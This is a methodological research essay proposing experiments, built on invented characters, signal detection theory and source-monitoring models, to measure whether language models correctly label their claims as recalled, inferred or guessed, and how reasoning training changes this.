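The easiest way to know a fact's origin is to invent the fact. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models on facts about fictional characters. One training example might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included 693 such pairs, with each question and answer worded in 30 ways. For 243 of the pairs, the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", appeared only in the test. A model that answers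 "Showing" can't be recalling a statement that Russ's spouse was born there, because no training text contained one.

Balesni and colleagues wanted to know whether models can combine facts without writing out their reasoning, so they didn't ask where the answers came from. Their wording would be a problem in a test of source monitoring, because "Russ's spouse" shows that the answer takes two steps. A model could label the answer "inferred" just by reading the question.

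The proposed test avoids this by asking the same question about every character and varying only what the training text states. For the invented chemist Mara Ellwood, the question is always "Where was Mara Ellwood born?"

| Kind of fact | What the training text states | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| Taught | Ellwood was born in Tarnholt. | Recalled |
| Derivable | Ellwood was born in the same town as Ivo Brand. Brand was born in Tarnholt. | Inferred |
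| Neither | Ellwood studied in Tarnholt. | Guessed |

Inferred and guessed claims are both inferences in the broad sense, but only inferred claims follow from what the model has stored. The last row recreates the Leeds answer, because the model has stored a connection between the person and the town but not her birthplace.

Each character would have hundreds of counterparts, and the training text would contain the same number of other facts about each of them, so a familiar name wouldn't reveal the right label, as it could in the sets that Saynova and colleagues built from well-known and invented people. The experimenter would train three copies of the model and rotate the characters, so that Ellwood's birthplace is taught in one copy, derivable in another and missing from the third. Any difference between the labels would then come from the fact's origin rather than from something about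 Ellwood or Tarnholt.

After this training, the experimenter has to check that the model learned what it was supposed to. The experimenter can use Calderon and colleagues' completion task with thinking switched off, where taught birthplaces should pass and the others should fail. The experimenter should also search the training text for sentences that mention both Ellwood and Tarnholt. A language model that writes 30 versions of the derivable facts might produce "Ellwood and Brand, both from Tarnholt", which would turn a derivable fact into a taught one.

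*SynthWorlds* (2025) shows how to embed invented facts in realistic text. It builds two matching sets of documents and tasks, one about real people and places and the other with their names replaced by invented ones. The difference between a model's scores on the two sets indicates how much its stored knowledge helps.

### Using a model with open training data

Instead of inventing facts, researchers can look up real ones in a model's training data. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) did this for nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million public web documents. For each of about 14,000 questions, they retrieved the 100 documents that best matched it and searched them for the answer. A language model then checked whether the surrounding text answered the question. The check was needed because "South Carolina", the answer to a question about a basketball championship, also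 appears in a report of a different game.

Of 3,610 questions from Google searches, 73.9% had the answer somewhere in the retrieved documents, and 66.2% passed the second check, so about one match in ten was a coincidence. One of the larger nanochat models got only 0.8% of the unsupported questions right, which suggests that the search missed few answers. The largest models got about a quarter of the supported questions right. Because a model often fails to produce a fact that its training text stated, the completion task is necessary here too.

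Nanochat isn't a reasoning model, but *Olmo 3* includes reasoning models and comes with all of its training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches the full training text of such models for passages that match a response word for word. The search takes 4.5 seconds for an average response. A match could confirm that the training text stated a birthplace, but the lack of a match couldn't confirm that the birthplace was missing, because a search for "Ellwood was born in Tarnholt" wouldn't find "the Tarnholt-born chemist".

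With invented facts, researchers can be more certain where an answer came from, but real facts are closer to what users ask about. A result that appears with both is unlikely to be due to the weaknesses of either.

### Step 2: ask for a claim and a label

The model first answers the question, then labels its answer "recalled", "inferred" or "guessed", each defined in one sentence. It also rates its confidence in the label from 1 to 6. This follows the standard procedure for people described in the HED Task Catalog's *Source Memory Task*, in which participants first say whether they recognise an item and then name its source.

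In half of the trials, the prompt should not mention labels, and the experimenter should record whether the model hedges. Lindsay and Johnson's eyewitnesses made fewer mistakes when asked for the source of their memories. If a model states a guess without hedging but labels it "guessed" when asked, the failure is in what it reports unprompted.

Only correct answers count for taught and derivable facts. If the model places Ellwood's birth in the wrong town, the answer came neither from the taught sentence nor from a sound derivation, so there is no known origin to check the label against. Lucky guesses will be rare because there are several hundred invented towns to choose from.

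### Telling readiness from confusion

The hit rate $H$ is the share of taught facts that the model labels "recalled", and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of derivable facts that it labels "recalled". The same share for facts that are neither taught nor derivable shows how often the model presents a guess as a memory.

Signal detection theory assumes that each claim comes with some amount of evidence that it was recalled, like the quantity $E$ in the earlier formula for human memory. Taught facts have more of this evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. The model labels a claim "recalled" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. If the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, the two rates give

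$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve. For example, $z(50\%)$ is 0, $z(80\%)$ is 0.84 and $z(20\%)$ is −0.84. The first quantity, $d'$ ("d-prime"), measures source discrimination. It is the distance between the centres of the two groups, in units of their spread. The second, $c$, measures the response criterion, as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. A negative $c$ means that the model readily says "recalled".

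Researchers already use these measures to study other decisions that language models make. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses them to test whether a model acts when it should. Laubrock used them in the comparison of human and AI texts described earlier.

The table gives an invented model before reasoning training and three ways it might change.

| | Taught facts labelled "recalled" ($H$) | Derivable facts labelled "recalled" ($F$) | $d'$ | $c$ |
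|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| After: readier to claim memory | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| After: worse at telling | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| After: easier recall | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |

In the "readier" row, the model presents half of its derived claims as memories, up from a fifth. $d'$ barely changes, and almost all of the difference is in $c$, because the model now labels claims "recalled" on less evidence. Instructions or a different reward might correct that.

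The "worse at telling" row has the same false-alarm rate, so a user would see just as many inferences labeled as recalled. But the hit rate hasn't risen along with the false-alarm rate, and $d'$ has halved. Asking this model to be more careful would make it withhold the label from many facts it really recalled.

The share of correct labels couldn't distinguish these two changes. With equal numbers of taught and derivable facts, it falls from 80% to 72.5% in one case and to 65% in the other, so the second change looks like a worse case of the same problem.

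The last row shows what could happen if training made stored facts easier to recall, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, and also easier to recognise as recalled. Here $c$ becomes negative even though the model is no more likely to call a derived fact a memory. This happens because $c$ is measured from the midpoint between the two groups, which shifted when the groups moved apart. It's therefore unsafe to interpret $c$ without the two rates it's calculated from.

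Precise estimates require many facts. With 200 taught and 200 derivable facts, the margin of error for the change in $d'$ in the "readier" row is about ±0.44. With 1,000 of each, it is about ±0.2. Rates of 0% or 100% are also a problem because they make $z$ infinite. Experimenters usually adjust such rates slightly, but the result then depends on the adjustment. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* reports that the models in its first experiment identified all their own words, and warns that $d'$ no longer measured discrimination properly.

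### Knowing a fact without knowing its source

A person can be sure they have heard a statement before but not remember who said it. In *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, Batchelder and Riefer (1990) developed a way to separately measure memory for the statement, memory for its source, and guessing. In 1996, Ute Bayen, Kevin Murnane and Edgar Erdfelder published the version that many psychologists now use.

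Heck, Arnold and Arnold (2017), in *TreeBUGS*, explain that version with an experiment in which 84 people learned statements from a doctor or a lawyer. In the test, they labelled each statement "doctor", "lawyer" or "new". Someone who recognises medical advice but forgets who gave it might guess "doctor" and be right. *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* notes that the usual score, the share of recognised items that people assign to the correct source, mixes memory with this kind of guessing.

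For a language model, taught and derivable facts can take the place of the two speakers, and facts that are neither can take the place of new statements. The chance that the model labels a taught fact "recalled" is then

$$P(\text{recalled} \mid \text{taught}) = Dd + D(1-d)a + (1-D)bg$$

Each term is one route to the label:

1. The model detects that it has grounds for its answer (probability $D$) and identifies them as a taught fact ($d$).
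2. It detects that it has grounds but can't identify them ($1-d$), and guesses "recalled" ($a$).
3. It detects no grounds ($1-D$), guesses that it has some anyway ($b$), and guesses that they are a taught fact ($g$).

Suppose $D$ is 0.9, $d$ is 0.7, $b$ is 0.4, and $a$ and $g$ are both 0.5. The three routes contribute 63%, 13.5% and 2%, so the model labels 78.5% of taught facts "recalled". For derivable facts, only the two guessing routes lead to "recalled". If $D$ and $d$ are the same for derivable facts, the model labels 15.5% of them "recalled".

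Measuring $D$ and $d$ separates two failures that $d'$ combines. A low $D$ means the model can't distinguish answers it recalled or derived from pure guesses. A low $d$ means it can, but can't tell recalled answers from derived ones. The second failure is less harmful to a user because a soundly derived answer is likely to be true.

Heck and colleagues explain that the full version has eight parameters, because $D$ and $d$ can differ between kinds of item. But three kinds of item with three possible labels provide only six independent numbers, so the experimenter has to assume that some parameters are equal. Assuming that $D$ is the same for taught and derivable facts, for instance, would be risky if reasoning training mainly affects derivation.

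### When the two methods disagree

The two methods can also give different answers about the same model. In the simplest case, the model always detects that it has grounds ($D = 1$). Then $H = d + (1-d)a$ and $F = (1-d)a$, so $d$, the multinomial model's measure of discrimination, is the difference between the two rates. For the model that became more likely to claim memory, $d$ falls by a quarter, from 0.60 to 0.45, even though signal detection theory shows almost no change in discrimination.

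The disagreement arises because the two methods make different assumptions about what happens when a judge becomes readier to say "recalled". In signal detection theory, the judge gives the extra "recalled" answers first to the items with the next most evidence, whereas in the multinomial model the extra answers are guesses unrelated to the evidence.

Psychologists have argued for decades about how to model source judgements. In *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, Batchelder, Riefer and Hu (1994) defended their approach against a critic who favoured signal detection theory, and questioned whether that theory's standard curves are valid for source judgements. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* fitted both kinds of model to five experiments that manipulated people's response bias, and found them about equally valid for measurement. That result may not hold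 for language models.

An experimenter can check this without choosing a theory. She takes the model from before reasoning training and pushes it to say "recalled" more often, for example by telling it that most of the questions concern facts stated in its training. Once it labels 50% of derivable facts "recalled", she measures its hit rate. If the hit rate is about 95%, a change in the model's readiness to say "recalled" is enough to explain the whole effect of training. Under the multinomial account with $d$ at 0.60, guessing could never have raised false alarms above 40%.

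Prompts should be able to produce such a shift. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found this pattern when models had to refuse unsafe requests and accept safe ones. Laubrock's models also responded to a stated base rate, although base models adjusted too little and most post-trained models too much. Checkpoints will therefore need prompts of different strengths, and the resulting pair of rates is what matters. In the main comparison, however, the wording and temperature must stay fixed. Otherwise, a change of prompt could be mistaken for an effect of training. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that it changes both discrimination and bias.

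### Step 3: compare checkpoints

*Olmo 3* suits the comparison because its developers released the base model and a checkpoint after each later stage of training. They also released RL-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. If a change appears after supervised training but not in RL-Zero, imitation is the likely cause. But the base model had already seen some chains of thought near the end of its training, so even RL-Zero involves some imitation.

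The experimenter should add the invented facts before reasoning training starts. Training each finished checkpoint on them instead might undo the effect that the test is meant to measure. Adding the facts earlier means rerunning the later training stages. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, post-training took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including repeated runs to find good settings. At the developers' price of $2 per processor-hour, that comes to at most about $440,000. The 7-billion-parameter model would be much cheaper.

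The checkpoints won't answer all the same questions correctly. If training makes weakly stored facts easier to recall, the later checkpoint will label some facts that the earlier one never produced, and these may be the hardest to recognise as recall. The main comparison should therefore use only facts that both checkpoints answer correctly.

The experimenter should test each checkpoint that can reason twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. With reasoning on, the experimenter also has to decide what text the model can still access when it chooses the label. Deleting the chain of thought may leave traces of it in the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token that the model uses when processing later tokens. The stored results for the words "Her birthplace is Tarnholt" depend on all the text before them, including the chain.

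In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" After each model answered, they asked it whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document's stored results before this second question never changed the reply. But when they replaced the stored results for the first question and its answer with those for the same question and answer from a run with a different document, the reply always matched that other run.

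The models evidently contained information about how the answer arose but had no words to express it. Afendulev and colleagues counted only runs in which the original reply was the expected one, so their results don't show how accurate such replies are in general. They also switched thinking off and compared documents with stored knowledge, not recall with inference. Still, the proposed test needs separate conditions for the words and the stored results.

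| Condition when the model chooses a label | What it can use |
|---|---|
| Reasoning off | The question, the answer and the stored results from answering |
| Reasoning on, chain kept | The chain of thought as well |
| Chain deleted, stored results for the answer kept | Possible traces of the chain, but not its words |
| Chain deleted, question and answer processed afresh | Only the question and answer, plus the weights |

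If $d'$ is high with the chain but collapses in both conditions without it, the model was relying on the written chain. If $d'$ collapses only when the model processes the text afresh, the model was using an unwritten trace. If $d'$ is lower with the chain than without it, the likely cause is the read-back described earlier.

### What each training signal predicts

The explanations for invented facts discussed earlier predict different results.

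| Training signal | Stage where the change should appear | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rewards discourage "I don't know" | Reinforcement learning, including RL-Zero | Fewer "guessed" labels, $d'$ steady |
| Answer rewards strengthen false claims made on the way | Reinforcement learning | More "recalled" labels, but only for claims from rewarded chains |
| Imitated reasoning teaches a student to assert facts it doesn't hold | Supervised training, and much less in RL-Zero | More "recalled" labels for all three kinds of fact, $d'$ lower |
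| Preference training rewards confident detail | Preference training | Fewer hedges unprompted, labels much the same when asked |
| Noise and randomness | Reinforcement learning | Labels change from run to run, $d'$ lower, little change in $c$ |

Imitation should lower $d'$ if the student writes "I recall" regardless of where the claim came from. Suppose the model from the first row of the worked example does this in three of every eight answers and labels the rest as before. Its hit rate rises to 87.5% and its false-alarm rate to 50%, so $d'$ falls from 1.68 to 1.15. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity could show whether the model fails to distinguish recall from inference or only fails to report the difference.

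To test the second row, the experimenter would include some invented characters in the reinforcement learning questions and save every chain of thought. They could then compare false claims from rewarded chains with false claims from failed chains about the same characters. Besides using a multiple-choice test, *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* measures the probability the model assigns to a claim given the question, which would also suit this comparison. That probability rose sharply after the training step that rewarded a claim, but did not rise comparably for claims from questions outside the training.

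Real training probably combines several of these signals, so a finished model could show a mixture of their effects. Comparing training stages can separate the signals only if they act at different stages, and three of the five rows involve reinforcement learning. To separate those three, researchers would need to change the reward in otherwise identical runs, as Wei and colleagues did with abstention.

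### Labels learned as style

A model might learn which label usually goes with which kind of question without using any information about its own memory. The risk is greatest if the experimenter trains it on labelled examples. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data to teach it to recognise AI writing. The model improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A model trained to label invented birthplaces could fail in the same way on real ones. It's safer to define the labels in the prompt than to train the model on them.

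Even then, some models won't use the labels properly. When Jiao and colleagues asked models to separate first-hand testimony from hearsay, small open models labeled nearly everything hearsay. A model like that should count as unable to take the test, since its labels give almost no information about how well it can tell the categories apart.

A control with a second model would show whether the labels depend on private information. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) applies a similar standard to judgements about grammar, counting a model's reports as self-knowledge only if they fit that model better than they fit a similar one. The control here would be a copy of the model that never learned the invented facts, which would read each question and answer and choose a label. Because every question has the same form, the copy should score a $d'$ near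 0. If it scores higher, something in the wording reveals the answer's origin. If the copy can also read the chain of thought, however, it may do as well as the first model, because a line like "Brand was born in Tarnholt, so Ellwood was too" shows that the answer was inferred.

### Facts that don't behave like ordinary ones

Facts taught by fine-tuning may be harder to combine than facts learned in the original training. The models that Balesni and colleagues tested answered almost every question about a single fact correctly. On questions that required combining facts, they did well with a chain of thought but no better than chance without one. If the same happened in the proposed test, there would be almost no correct derived answers to label when reasoning is off.

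A test could avoid this problem in two ways, because the same models could combine two facts without writing out the steps if both appeared in one training document, or if one came from their original training. For example, after learning only that Kevin liked Python, they could often name the creator of his favourite programming language. So the test could teach the model that some characters were born "in the capital of Norway", and the model could derive Oslo using what it already knew. Mixing the invented facts into the late stages of the original training would also make them more like ordinary facts, though it would cost more.

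Silent derivation creates the reverse problem in stronger models. If a model works out Oslo without writing anything down, "recalled" is still the wrong label, but the model has no written step to notice. The test should report such cases separately. They are probably rare in small models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that silent two-step reasoning only began to appear in its largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and that adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage over guessing. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, fewer than 0.5% of cases were facts that a model knew without thinking but hadn't encoded, although the tested facts were chosen to be hard to guess.

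Reinforcement learning can turn a rewarded inference into a stored fact, so the experimenter should also keep the main test characters out of that training and repeat the completion task at every checkpoint.

### Errors by model judges

The invented-fact version hardly needs a judge, because a simple program can check for the name of a town and one of three labels. Judges matter more when the facts are real. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of the taught facts as derivable and 10% of the derivable facts as taught. The model from the first row of the worked example would then appear to have rates of 74% and 26%, and its $d'$ would fall from 1.68 to 1.29.

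A constant error of this kind would affect all checkpoints in much the same way, but an error that changes with training can look like an effect of training. Yang and colleagues compared their judging model with people on 200 answers. Agreement was 89% before reinforcement learning and 95% after it. The judge never accepted an answer that people had rejected, so all its mistakes were correct answers marked wrong. In that sample, measured accuracy would have risen by about six points even if the model had answered no more questions correctly. The change in agreement could be chance in so small a sample, but people should still check a judge's decisions at every checkpoint.
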